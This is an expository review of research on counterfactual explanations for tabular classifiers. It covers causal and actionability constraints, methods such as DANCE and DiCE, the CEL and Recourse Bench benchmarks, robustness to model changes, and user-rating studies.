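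A method that ignores causal links between features still makes a causal assumption, that each feature can change without affecting the others. Rules can partly avoid this assumption because some links are certain even when the full causal graph is unknown. For example, we know that earning a degree takes time, even if we don't know how education affects income.

### Building the rules into the search

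DANCE, the method that Bobek and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such links while it searches. If an expert's relationships conflict with those it learns from data, DANCE uses the expert's. It rejects any candidate that changes a fixed feature or falls outside an allowed range. A candidate that departs from the learned relationships only receives a penalty, which the search weighs against distance, the number of changes and similarity to the counterfactuals it has already found.

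For numerical features, the penalty is

(1/n) · Σ (value − value predicted from the features it depends on)²

where n is the number of features. For categories, or numbers grouped into bands, it depends on how probable each value is given the values it depends on. A value with a 50% probability adds 0.69 before averaging, and one with a 1% probability adds 4.6.

DANCE's penalty pulls people towards typical values, whereas the three-step calculation by Karimi and colleagues keeps each person's difference from them. If savings are typically 10% of income, DANCE's penalty pulls an applicant who earns $60,000 towards savings of $6,000. The three-step calculation gives $4,000, because it keeps this applicant's $2,000 shortfall. DANCE's relationships describe what is normal in the data, and Bobek and colleagues say that the learned ones shouldn't be read as causes. The method can reject a good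 suggestion because of a spurious link, or accept a bad one because a link is missing.

Adding the penalty improved plausibility, measured by how well rows fit the learned relationships, by about 20%. But the sets became less diverse and changed more features, because changing one feature now tends to require changing others.

Bobek and colleagues also tried DANCE at an email marketing company, using a graph drawn by marketing experts. The method could change features like the subject line and the sending hour, but not the topic. For 3,248 (65%) of 5,000 campaigns that a classifier had marked as bad, it found at least one change that altered the classifier's prediction. Most of the suggestions changed only one feature, usually the hour. The classifier was right about only 67% of campaigns, and the researchers didn't report whether more people opened the emails.

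### Trying every permitted change to one feature

A counterfactual search returns a few rows, so it can't show whether changing a feature generally helps. Cheon and colleagues measure this with a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to one feature that lead to the desired class. Each change includes its known side effects on other features.

In their small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve this person with two loans, refuse them with one, and approve them with none, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the person can't act on it.

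When a feature has too many possible values to try, the method takes a random sample. If none of 500 sampled changes works, we can be 99% confident that less than 1% of all possible changes would work. A narrow range of values could still work.

The score depends on the range of values permitted, so it does not measure a person's chance of success. Suppose the invented lender's applicant may have any income from $0 to $200,000. Incomes of $60,000 or more lead to approval, so income scores 70%. If the range stops at $80,000, the score falls to 25%, although neither the lender nor the applicant has changed. A score of zero is more informative if the permitted range is wide enough.

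If every feature scores zero, the person either has to change several features together or has no permitted way to get approved. In the first case, Cheon and colleagues suggest warning people that changing one feature won't be enough. In the second, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developers or regulators.

Withholding advice that can't work is sensible, but withholding every explanation seems wrong. People who can't change a refusal by changing their own circumstances have more reason than most to contest it, and being told "no change open to you would alter this decision" helps them do so. A lender should say this only after an exhaustive search. Cheon and colleagues could check every permitted row because they had converted their data to a limited number of values. A method like DANCE only samples candidates, so it can miss a change that would work.

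### Limits that differ from person to person

Rules that apply to everyone still don't account for what a particular person can't do. One applicant may be able to ask for a smaller loan, while another needs the full amount for a car. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when people rule out features before the search begins. It used artificial loan data modelled on German Credit, in which at most four features could change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration.

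They compared two methods. The first is given the true causal equations, searches a grid of possible actions and accepts only plausible results. The second, iCARMA, is a faster neural network designed to favor plausible results, but it can return implausible ones. A result counts as plausible if it is at least as likely under the estimated data distribution as the person's original row.

| Features the person can change | Grid search: success | iCARMA: success | iCARMA: plausible results |
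|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When only two features can change, the grid search finds no counterfactual for nearly half the people. iCARMA appears to avoid this problem, but more than half of its counterfactuals in this setting are less likely than the person's original row. Some of the grid search's failures come from its strict plausibility rule. Dropping that rule raised the success rate, though the rate still fell as people ruled out more features.

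When people ranked features by difficulty without ruling any out, the grid search's success rate stayed at 95.9%. But even when the penalty for changing a feature rose steadily with its difficulty, 44% of the suggestions involved the person's least preferred feature. Someone who ranks a feature last because they can't change it may still be told to change it.

Budde and colleagues used random numbers for the preferences in these tests because they had no data on what real people can change. Real limits probably occur together. For example, a person with no spare income may also be unable to save, borrow less or repay faster. In a further simulation, the researchers gave different groups different sets of changeable features. This revealed gaps in cost and plausibility between the groups that were hidden when a single rule applied to everyone. The size of those gaps depends on the researchers'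 assumptions.

When no permitted change would alter the classifier's decision, the next step is to find out which rules exclude the changes that would. A person might reconsider a limit on working hours, but nobody can relax the rule that age never falls. If the only obstacles are rules that can't be relaxed, more searching won't help. Someone else would have to act, such as a lender who reviews the case by hand or changes the model. Budde and colleagues also suggest public support, so that the applicant doesn't bear the whole burden.

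### Is the search or the model at fault?

A counterfactual may make no sense because the search missed a sensible row or because the model responds in a senseless way. Running the model once more can often show which. For example, a counterfactual might give a 22-year-old a professional degree without making her older. We can raise her age to 29 and run the model again. If it still predicts a high income, a better search would have found this row. If the prediction flips back, the original result depended on pairing a professional degree with an age of 22, a combination that doesn't occur.

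Cheon and colleagues found a clear case of the second kind. Under an XGBoost model for the Give Me Some Credit data, a change to income alone could get an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 approved only if income fell by at least $581. They tried hundreds of other incomes for this person, so a poor search is an unlikely explanation. A rule that income never falls would keep this counterfactual out of the applicant's letter, but it wouldn't change how the model treats people.

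As on HELOC, the choice of model also affects how many people have any route to approval. On German Credit, 7.4% of refused applicants had no route under logistic regression, compared with 28.6% under a random forest. On Give Me Some Credit, the figures were 15.6% under logistic regression and 0.2% under a random forest. The researchers checked every permitted row, so these differences don't come from an incomplete search. No type of model was best on both datasets, so a lender would have to test its own model.

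In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) try to fix the model itself. During training, their method repeatedly generates counterfactuals, pairs each with a real row from the desired class, and adjusts the model to score the real row higher for that class and the counterfactual lower. This makes the model less likely to assign the desired class to rows that look unlike real ones. The method also takes counterfactuals from early in the search, when they have barely changed, and trains the model to keep them in their original class.

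If a feature is immutable, such as age, the method copies its value from the counterfactual into the real row before comparing the two. That feature then can't count against the counterfactual, and the model has to rely more on features that people can change.

The table compares the resulting neural networks with conventionally trained ones on four tabular datasets. The same search method produced the counterfactuals for both. The first two columns measure implausibility, so a fall is an improvement. Cost is the distance to a valid counterfactual when age can't change.

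| Dataset | Average distance to real rows | Mismatch with the distribution of real rows | Cost | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No significant change | Down 34% | No significant change | 99% to 68% |
| California housing | Down 11% | Down 63% | Down 44% | 100% to 100% |
| Credit card default | Down 10% | Down 50% | Up 18% | 100% to 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Down 11% | Down 25% | Down 66% | 100% to 94% |

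Training the model differently therefore makes counterfactuals more plausible, which means the implausible ones were partly due to conventional training. On Adult, though, the two measures give conflicting results. This can happen because a row halfway between two groups of people may be fairly close to both on average while resembling neither. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that Adult's many categorical features made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training.

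The fall in validity matters more for the people concerned. On Adult, about a third of the searches now fail, and the other columns cover only those that succeed, so some of the gain in plausibility could come from losing the difficult cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would succeed more often and that the lost counterfactuals may have been useless. Both points are credible, but a refused applicant would want to know whether a longer search would have found them a counterfactual or whether the one they lost would have been useless.

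Protecting age also had uneven effects. The model's sensitivity to age fell by about a third on Adult and to zero on the credit card data, but rose on Give Me Some Credit. Other features can stand in for a protected one, as a long credit history can for age. The method handles only fixed features, ranges and one-way changes. It has no rule linking education to age, so counterfactuals for a model trained this way could still add a degree without raising the person's age.

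### When to hide an immutable feature

The survey of recourse distinguishes two questions a refused loan applicant might ask: which profile would have got the loan, and which actions would have led to that profile. A row that changes the applicant's race can help answer the first question, but is a mistake if the applicant is asking the second.

Counterfactuals meant as advice should follow all the rules and respect the person's own limits. A suggestion to become younger takes up a place in the set without being useful, and it may be insulting. In an audit, race and sex should be free to vary, and it helps to vary them while keeping every other feature fixed.

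Someone checking their own file for errors needs a third setting. The lender may have typed the wrong date of birth, so a counterfactual that changes their age from 52 to 25 could point to the mistake, even though it would make no sense as advice.

In practice, this means running the search more than once and labelling each set with the rules used to produce it. Otherwise, when a rule holds race fixed, an applicant could mistake the lack of changes to race for evidence that race played no part in the decision.

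## What benchmarks show

A method can satisfy every real-world constraint and still return distant or repetitive suggestions, so researchers use benchmarks to compare methods on all the properties. They choose some datasets, train one or more classifiers on each, and pick people whom a classifier puts in the undesired class. They then run every method on the same predictions and average its scores on measures such as validity, distance and number of changed features. The averages cover far more people than a few printed examples, but they depend on which datasets, classifiers and people the researchers chose.

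### DiCE against simpler searches

In 2020, Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with simpler methods on Adult, German Credit, LendingClub and COMPAS. For each dataset, they explained 500 predictions chosen at random from the test data and requested between one and ten counterfactuals for each prediction. The German Credit test set has only 200 rows, so either some people appeared more than once or the sample there was smaller.

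One baseline ran the search of Wachter and colleagues from several random starting points, and another was DiCE without the reward for diversity. Nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. The baselines did well with a single counterfactual but produced more duplicates and failures as the sets grew. On COMPAS, which has only one continuous feature, neither baseline found more than six counterfactuals for anyone.

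DiCE's sets were also more diverse. On LendingClub, with ten counterfactuals per person, they were up to eleven times as far apart on the continuous features as the other methods' sets. DiCE's counterfactuals were also further from the original input. The diversity result is unsurprising, since only DiCE optimized for diversity. The validity result is more informative, because it shows that many of the counterfactuals returned by the simpler searches were of no use.

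Russell's method works only for linear classifiers, but it was a fairer comparison for DiCE because it also looks for different options. DiCE's sets were more diverse than Russell's on every dataset. On Adult and LendingClub, they were also closer to the original input and changed fewer features. One method can therefore beat another on both diversity and proximity, even though the two conflict. But these averages cover only the people for whom Russell's method returned a full set.

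### A simulated reader

Mothilal and colleagues also wanted to know whether a set of counterfactuals would help someone predict the classifier's other decisions. In place of a person, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier trained only on the original input and the counterfactuals. It gives each new row the class of the most similar training row. They drew 1,000 random rows around the original input, up to 0.5, 1 or 2 MADs away on the continuous features, and compared its predictions with those of the real classifier.

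They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of rows guessed to be in the desired class that really are) with recall (the share of rows in the desired class that the reader finds). On Adult, with four counterfactuals and a radius of 0.5 MADs, the simulated reader scored 0.44. LIME's linear approximation of the classifier scored 0.19, although LIME used 5,000 sampled rows and the reader only five.

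The reader beat LIME in most settings. One exception was LendingClub with ten counterfactuals and the smallest radius, where the reader had higher precision (0.61 against 0.19) but missed so many rows in the desired class that its F1 fell below LIME's. The reader's F1 of 0.44 on income prediction is also low. If precision and recall were equal, more than half of its guesses of a high income would be wrong.

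The experiment gives little evidence that diversity helps. Sets from the simpler searches led to about the same F1 as DiCE's, except on LendingClub. F1 also rose quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough for this kind of reader.

A nearest-neighbour reader can also put the income cutoff in the wrong place. Suppose the invented lender's applicant earns $40,000 and the only counterfactual shown has an income of $60,000, the lowest the lender would accept if the applicant's other details stayed the same. The simulated reader puts the cutoff halfway between the two incomes, at $50,000, and wrongly predicts that $51,000 is enough. It would put the cutoff in the right place if the counterfactual had an income of $80,000, so the test can favor counterfactuals about twice as far away as they need to be. A person who knew that $60,000 was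 the lowest sufficient income would not make this mistake.

### Eight methods on 140 datasets

Bobek and colleagues compared their method DANCE, which penalizes broken relationships between features, with seven others on 140 datasets. They used one type of classifier and requested three counterfactuals per person. For each property, they ranked the methods from 1 to 8 and averaged the ranks. A difference of at least 0.75 in average rank counted as statistically significant.

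DANCE ranked first for plausibility and sparsity, but DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues produced significantly more diverse sets. Wachter's method ranked high for diversity but low for plausibility. Bobek and colleagues conclude that increasing plausibility often reduces diversity, because strong relationships between features leave fewer plausible ways to vary a row.

That explanation is reasonable, but Wachter's method is an odd example of it. The method has no way to look for diversity, so the researchers ran it three times and got different counterfactuals because the search is partly random. If the search ends at three unusual points that are far apart, the set will score well on diversity and badly on plausibility, even if a plausible and equally diverse set exists.

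The plausibility ranking also favors DANCE, because it uses the same formula that DANCE is designed to minimize. LUX, another method in the comparison, returns only real rows from the data, yet it ranked below DANCE. The formula rewards rows that fit the average relationships between features, and real people seldom fit them exactly. If savings are typically 10% of income, an invented row with exactly 10% scores better than most real customers.

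Bobek and colleagues also combine the ranks into one number, the area of a radar chart on which each property has its own axis. That area depends on the order of the axes. If a method ranks first on two of four properties and second on the other two, its area is 12.5% larger when the two first places are on adjacent axes than when they are on opposite ones. The separate ranks are more useful to a reader who cares about particular properties.

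### No overall winner in *CEL*

In July 2026, Furman and colleagues published *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, 13 of them for classification. They split each dataset into five parts and tested the methods on each part after training on the other four. For classification they used logistic regression and a neural network.

No method was best on every measure. Among the seven methods plotted for single predictions, CADEX returned the closest counterfactuals, but these were often in regions with few real rows. PPCEF and C-CHVAE, which both use a model of the data, were nearly always valid and did well on plausibility. DiCE changed the smallest share of features, but its counterfactuals were only moderately plausible. Average run time ranged from 12 seconds for C-CHVAE to nearly eight minutes for CEGP.

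This is consistent with the conflicts between properties, and it makes a single ranking of methods hard to justify. But *CEL* doesn't measure diversity, so it can't show which method gives a person the best set of options.

### *Recourse Bench* and its 27 methods

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, June 2026) has the largest collection of methods. It covers roughly 200 combinations of 27 methods, four main datasets and four types of classifier. The researchers explain at most 50 predictions for each combination, which is a small sample. If a method succeeds for 37 of 50 people, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

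A programming mistake can make a good method look bad, so Ahmed and colleagues tried to reproduce the results in the original papers. They counted a number as a match if it was within 15% of the published one. All 32 numbers matched for CFVAE, which generates counterfactuals with a neural network, but only 36 of 72 matched for ROAR, which tries to keep counterfactuals valid when the classifier changes. They did not make this comparison for DiCE, but they confirmed on COMPAS that it gives more diverse sets than versions without the diversity term.

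As in *CEL*, no method was best overall. The choice of classifier also made a large difference. On COMPAS, 11 of the 22 methods that ran under both a linear classifier and a neural network had lower validity under the neural network. LARR, another method meant to withstand changes to the classifier, fell from 100% to zero, while the Gravitational method rose from 10% to 80%. In *CEL*, Furman and colleagues average results across their two classifiers, so a method like LARR would appear to have a validity of 50%, which is not its validity under either classifier.

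Some of the numbers are less stable than the researchers suggest. They repeated the COMPAS test on four random samples of people and concluded that the results varied little. Within those four samples that is mostly true. But the repeated test doesn't always agree with the main one:

| Method on COMPAS | Measure | Main test | Average of four samples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFVAE, neural network | Validity | 38% | 77% | 3% |
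| DiCE, linear classifier | Distance | 0.348 | 1.245 | 0.079 |
| LARR, neural network | Validity | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two gaps are too large for the choice of people to explain. Some setting probably differed between the tests. LARR's failure looks real, but DiCE's distance here isn't safe to rely on until someone explains the difference.

### Five counterfactuals for each person

Most of *Recourse Bench* scores one counterfactual per person. In a separate test on German Credit, Ahmed and colleagues requested up to five from each of CEMSP, COLS, Diverse Dist. and DiCE. CEMSP looks for the smallest groups of features that a person would have to change. COLS looks for easy changes when it's unknown which ones the person finds hard. Diverse Dist. picks real rows from the desired class and moves from the original input towards them. The distances are Euclidean, on features scaled from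 0 to 1.

| Method | Classifier | Set validity | Distance between counterfactuals | Distance from original input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEMSP | Linear | 38% | 1.246 | 0.752 |
| CEMSP | Neural network | 74% | 0.919 | 0.928 |
| COLS | Linear | 97.6% | 0.868 | 0.811 |
| COLS | Neural network | 97.6% | 0.883 | 0.799 |
| DiCE | Linear | 100% | 0.794 | 1.023 |
| DiCE | Neural network | 100% | 1.073 | 1.104 |
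| Diverse Dist. | Neural network | 100% | 0.263 | 0.227 |

With CEMSP, many people would get no usable counterfactual. Its set validity was 74%, and exactly 74% of people had at least one valid counterfactual, which suggests that the others had none, rather than that everyone had three or four valid ones out of five. Under the linear classifier, 62% had none. CEMSP still has the largest average distance between counterfactuals in the table, because the average covers only valid ones, so ranking the methods by diversity alone would put it first.

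COLS gives everyone at least one valid counterfactual, and about one counterfactual in 40 is invalid. If each person received five, most people would get only valid ones.

DiCE gives everyone a fully valid set. Under the neural network, its options are further apart than any other method's, but also further from the person's current situation. Under the linear classifier, its options are further away and less varied than those from COLS, so COLS offers the better set unless the occasional failure matters a great deal. DiCE was also slow under the neural network, taking 438 seconds for the whole test, or about nine seconds per person if there were 50 people, compared with 1.2 seconds for Diverse Dist.

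The counterfactuals from Diverse Dist. are all valid and close to the original input. They are only about a quarter as far apart as DiCE's, but relative to their distance from the input, they are just as spread out. Two counterfactuals that are each 0.227 from the input can be at most 0.454 apart, and these are 0.263 apart on average. Their low diversity score is therefore largely a result of staying close to the input. An applicant might prefer five small changes to five large ones, provided the small ones involve different actions.

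The averages can't show whether the counterfactuals in a set suggest different actions. Every method got a perfect score for uniqueness, but so would Set A, the three nearly identical pay rises in the invented lender example. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many features differ between the counterfactuals in a set, which would help readers tell whether five counterfactuals suggest different actions or variations on the same one.

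### Seven features out of seven

In the main COMPAS test, the methods ClaPROAR, RBR and ROAR change all seven features for every person they succeed with, and PROBE does the same under the linear classifier. Ahmed and colleagues say age group, race and sex are immutable when describing the experiment, but they later call all seven features actionable and conclude that a person would have to change every part of their profile.

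The distances suggest a different explanation. Sex is coded as 0 or 1, so changing it completely adds at least 1 to the distance, but ClaPROAR's average distance under the neural network is only 0.200. The same pattern appears on the other datasets with immutable features.

| ClaPROAR, neural network | Columns changed | Average distance | Typical change per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 of 7 | 0.200 | 0.076 |
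| Credit default | 20 of 20 | 0.208 | 0.047 |
| Adult | 51 of 51 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

For most people, then, ClaPROAR must be moving every column by a tiny amount. It might move sex from 0 to 0.08 and married from 1 to 0.99, which are values no real person has. These changes break the rule about immutable features, but they are too small to amount to changing a person's sex from female to male.

Rounding the categories to possible values would undo most of these changes. It might also undo the new prediction, and then the reported validity would be too high. A benchmark should convert each counterfactual into a possible row before scoring it, then run the classifier on that row and check the row against the rules. Without these steps, the seven changes and the reported validity don't describe advice that a person could receive.

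### Is DiCE sparse?

DiCE changed the fewest features of the seven methods plotted in *CEL*, but it ranked closer to the middle in *Recourse Bench*. On the Adult dataset, it made the eighth-fewest changes among 21 methods with the linear classifier and the 12th-fewest among 24 with the neural network.

The benchmarks probably disagree about DiCE mainly because they compare it with different methods. *Recourse Bench* includes CoGS and CVAS, which each change only about one column on Adult, while *CEL* includes neither. Both benchmarks include C-CHVAE, and DiCE changes fewer columns than C-CHVAE in *CEL* and in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and classifier in *Recourse Bench*. The exception is Adult with the neural network, where DiCE changes 10.0 columns and C-CHVAE changes 6.5.

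The encoding also affects how methods compare. Ahmed and colleagues count one-hot columns instead of features, which favors methods that adjust numbers over those that change categories.

A third possible reason is that "DiCE" is now a library with several search methods, and *CEL* does not specify which one it uses. Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024) tested three of them in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. On German Credit, which has 20 features, the version that changes features at random altered 1.8 features on average, while the genetic version, which combines and mutates candidate rows, altered 11.9. In the one German Credit set they print for an applicant near the average, the random version made 1.2 changes per row and the genetic version made 7.2.

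DiCE's validity depends on the version. Its nearly perfect validity in 2020 came from a search that used the classifier's gradients. Brughmans and colleagues tested a version that doesn't use gradients, so that all methods had the same access to the model. It found a valid counterfactual for only 70% of people under a neural network and 63% under a random forest. It took about two minutes per person for the neural network and more than half an hour for the random forest.

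### When the classifier changes

A lender may replace its model while an applicant spends a year acting on a counterfactual. *Recourse Bench* tests seven methods under this kind of change, which nearly all of them were designed to handle. Ahmed and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a classifier trained on German Credit, then checked them with one trained on a related dataset, South German Credit. They call the second classifier the future model, although its dataset is a shifted version of the first and not necessarily newer.

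The table gives the results for the neural network. The last column is the second divided by the first, because the published figures for the future model count people who never had a valid counterfactual as failures.

| Method | Valid at first | Valid under both models | Share of valid ones that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAS | 92% | 42% | 46% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% | 70% |
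| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More than half of the valid counterfactuals from APAS stopped working when new data changed the classifier, even though APAS is designed to keep them valid under plausible model changes. The change may have been larger than APAS's guarantee covers. With PROBE, only a third of the people had a counterfactual that worked under both the original and the changed classifier.

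LARR's perfect result needs some caution because the method failed for everyone on COMPAS under a neural network. Its counterfactuals may also survive retraining because they require larger changes. There are no distances for the retraining test, but on the three other datasets LARR's average distance under the neural network is between seven and 18 times that of Wachter's method. Advice to double one's income, for example, will still work under many future models but is not very helpful to an applicant.

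Brughmans and colleagues ran a simpler test on 40 datasets. They generated counterfactuals for one classifier and checked them with another type of classifier trained on the same data. Their own method, NICE, finds the nearest real row that the classifier correctly puts in the desired class. One version returns that row unchanged. Another copies values from that row into the original input until the prediction changes.

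Among counterfactuals generated for a neural network, 94% of those that were real training rows were still valid when checked with a random forest, against 68% of those with few changes. For counterfactuals generated for a random forest and checked with a neural network, the figures were 81% and 64%. Both methods find a counterfactual for every input, so missing cases don't affect the comparison. Real rows hold up better because the second classifier was also trained on them, but they change more features and are further from the original input.

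Classifiers can disagree even when they are about equally accurate, especially where data are sparse. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for counterfactuals that would get the desired prediction from seven different classifiers at once, including neural networks, random forests and XGBoost.

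DensityFlow trains an additional classifier to separate the real classes from random noise. Rows of the desired class are common where this classifier easily tells them from noise. DensityFlow then learns to move the original input into one of these dense regions while changing it as little as possible. It also queries the seven classifiers about the rows it reaches, so that they too assign the result to the desired class.

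| Dataset | DensityFlow: validity | DensityFlow: distance | Best rival: validity | Best rival: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90% | 1.60 | 75% | 2.61 |
| COMPAS | 73% | 1.18 | 61% | 1.54 |
| HELOC | 76% | 1.81 | 77% | 1.64 |
| Blood donors | 66% | 1.53 | 51% | 1.55 |

On three of the four datasets, DensityFlow produced valid counterfactuals more often than the best competing method, and they were closer to the original inputs. On HELOC, the two methods performed about equally. Removing the density guidance lowered DensityFlow's validity on Adult to 82%, which supports the idea that counterfactuals in dense regions are safer.

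However, these validities are averages over the seven classifiers, so with an average of 90%, fewer than 90% of the counterfactuals may satisfy all seven. If every unsuccessful counterfactual failed under just one classifier, only 31% would satisfy them all. On COMPAS, the average is low enough that possibly none did. The share that satisfies every classifier would be more useful to an applicant who may face any of several lenders.

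Steering counterfactuals towards common profiles can also disadvantage people in rare circumstances. Tan and colleagues point out that unusual cases can be legitimate and that past data may cover some groups poorly. They recommend reporting results separately for such groups.

### What an average leaves out

Leaving failures out of a method's average distance can reverse its comparison with other methods. On COMPAS with the linear classifier, Gravitational succeeded for only five of 50 people, probably the easiest cases, yet its average distance, 0.119, was the shortest of any method. In a repeat of the test with more people, its average rose to 0.294. With the neural network, the five methods with the shortest distances all failed for at least 16% of people.

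When methods sometimes fail to find a counterfactual, one remedy is to compare two methods only on people for whom both succeed, which is roughly what Mothilal and colleagues did with Russell's method. This is fair to both methods, but it removes the hardest cases. Brughmans and colleagues instead gave a method the worst rank whenever it failed. That keeps everyone in the comparison, but a poor average rank can then result from either poor counterfactuals or missing ones. Reporting validity next to each distance, and comparing distances on the same people, avoids both problems.

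Single rows can also score well when the set as a whole is bad. Yuan and colleagues requested five counterfactuals per person but did not measure diversity, and they counted a person as a success if at least one of the five was valid. By their averages, the best method on Adult was Alibi-CFRL, which learns to generate counterfactuals by trial and error. It had a validity of 97% and changed the fewest features.

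The researchers also print the method's five counterfactuals for a separated man of 41 with capital gains of $2,174. All five raise his capital gains to between $9,349 and $9,539 and make him one or two years younger, so they are nearly identical and impossible to act on. One also changes his native country, which the researchers had declared immutable. Across the Adult dataset, only 3.5% of the method's counterfactuals satisfied all the researchers' rules, and the other three methods did worse.

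None of these benchmarks had people read the counterfactuals, although Mothilal and colleagues called a study with people the "gold-standard test". Ahmed and colleagues describe their distances as stand-ins for whether someone could act on a suggestion. The German Credit test did not measure whether applicants would prefer DiCE's five distant options or the five nearby ones from Diverse Dist.

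## What people say when they rate counterfactuals

Few researchers have asked people what they think of counterfactuals. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods. Only 21% of the studies included an evaluation by users, and only 7% used one to compare methods. A method could therefore score best on benchmarks of distance and sparsity and still produce suggestions that users dislike.

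### Seven measures against people's ratings

In 2026, Liedeker and colleagues had 167 online participants rate 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The participants answered five questions about each counterfactual, including how plausible it was, whether it gave enough detail and how satisfying it was. The researchers combined the answers into one quality score, then correlated all six ratings with seven calculated measures.

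Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with rated quality (r = 0.307), accounting for about 9% of the variation. This score is high when a counterfactual is close to real rows of its new class and far from rows of other classes. Every other measure had a correlation between -0.1 and 0.1.

The results for the separate datasets look different:

| Dataset | Main pattern | Correlations |
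|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | More changes and larger distances go with lower scores | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | A higher trust score and higher "completeness" go with higher scores | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | Nothing significant | Weak, in both directions |

Completeness here is the share of the model's five most important features, weighted by their SHAP values, that the counterfactual changes.

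The signs of the correlations are easy to misread because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number is a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom dataset. That is correct only if they reversed the scores before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people preferred more changes, and a high trust score went with worse ratings. The differences between datasets remain either way.

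"Diversity" also correlated with ratings, negatively for mushrooms and positively for obesity. But Liedeker and colleagues' measure describes a single counterfactual, so we can't tell from these correlations whether people like varied sets.

The study could easily have missed real relationships. The sample size for the correlations is 85 counterfactuals, regardless of how many people rated them. If the three datasets had about 28 each, only correlations beyond roughly ±0.37 would be significant, and the ranges in the table begin at almost exactly that value. The study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. Seven measures, six ratings and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six would pass the usual 5% test even if no real relationships existed.

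All the counterfactuals also came from a single generation method. If that method rarely produces very implausible rows, for example, the study can't show how much people would dislike them. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

They then tested whether several measures together could predict a rating, trying all 127 combinations of the seven measures with five types of model. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating. Linear regression averaged −1.25, and random forests, the best type, averaged −0.47. In the example they examine most closely, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best random forest used three measures and reached 0.33. Adding more measures made the predictions worse.

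The evidence is too weak to support Liedeker and colleagues' view that this is a structural limitation of the measures. With five-fold testing, a model for one dataset would learn from about 22 counterfactuals, which is few for fitting seven measures. The 0.33 is also the best of 127 attempts, so it probably overstates how well that combination works. The study does show that a good score on these measures is not enough to assume that people will like the result.

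### Feasible and believable

None of the seven measures covers actionability, which Liedeker and colleagues suggest may influence people's ratings. Domnich and colleagues had asked people about it two years earlier. They wrote 30 short scenarios, based on the output of counterfactual methods for datasets such as Adult, and altered some to make them good or bad. In one, a divorced 31-year-old woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week, and the suggested way to earn more than average is to get a bachelor's degree.

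The researchers recruited 206 people online and excluded ten for careless answers, such as rating a change in someone's place of birth as feasible. Each person rated every scenario on eight qualities, which took 42 minutes on average. They published the ratings as a dataset called CounterEval.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to find which of the other seven ratings predict satisfaction. The last column of the table shows how much predicted satisfaction rises with one extra point on a rating if the other ratings stay the same. The scales run from 1 to 6, except complexity, which runs from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex).

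| Rating | What it means | Average | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | It explains how to reach a different outcome | 3.02 | |
| Trust | The changes would bring about that outcome | 3.16 | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | The changes are practical and realistic | 3.27 | +0.36 |
| Completeness | It is enough to explain the outcome | 3.38 | +0.17 |
| Complexity | It has the right amount of detail | −0.26 | +0.08 |
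| Consistency | Its parts don't contradict each other | 3.69 | +0.07 |
| Fairness | It is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | 3.89 | +0.02 |
| Understandability | The wording is clear | 4.82 | −0.07 |

The seven ratings together explain 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five still explain 58%, and completeness becomes the strongest predictor. The researchers made some of the scenarios bad on purpose, so the averages don't show how good counterfactuals usually are.

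Liedeker and colleagues could hardly predict satisfaction at all, but Domnich and colleagues predicted it well because they used each person's other opinions to do so. Someone who dislikes a scenario will probably mark it down on everything. "Trust" and "satisfaction" are also nearly the same question, since both are about whether the suggestion leads to another outcome. So the regression doesn't show that making a suggestion one point more believable would make people 0.36 points more satisfied. It also doesn't help a developer choose between two rows, unless the developer can calculate how feasible and believable people will find them.

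The tiny coefficient for fairness is also misleading. Every scenario that people rated unfair also got low satisfaction. A suggestion to change a person's gender is both unfair and infeasible, so fairness adds little once the regression includes feasibility.

On average, people found the scenarios slightly too simple and were a little more satisfied with more complex ones. This is weak evidence against always making the fewest possible changes. Complexity covers both the number of changes and the amount of detail in the text.

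Domnich and colleagues also report that people with medical or machine-learning experience gave different ratings (p = 0.016 and p = 0.030). But they tested six personal characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

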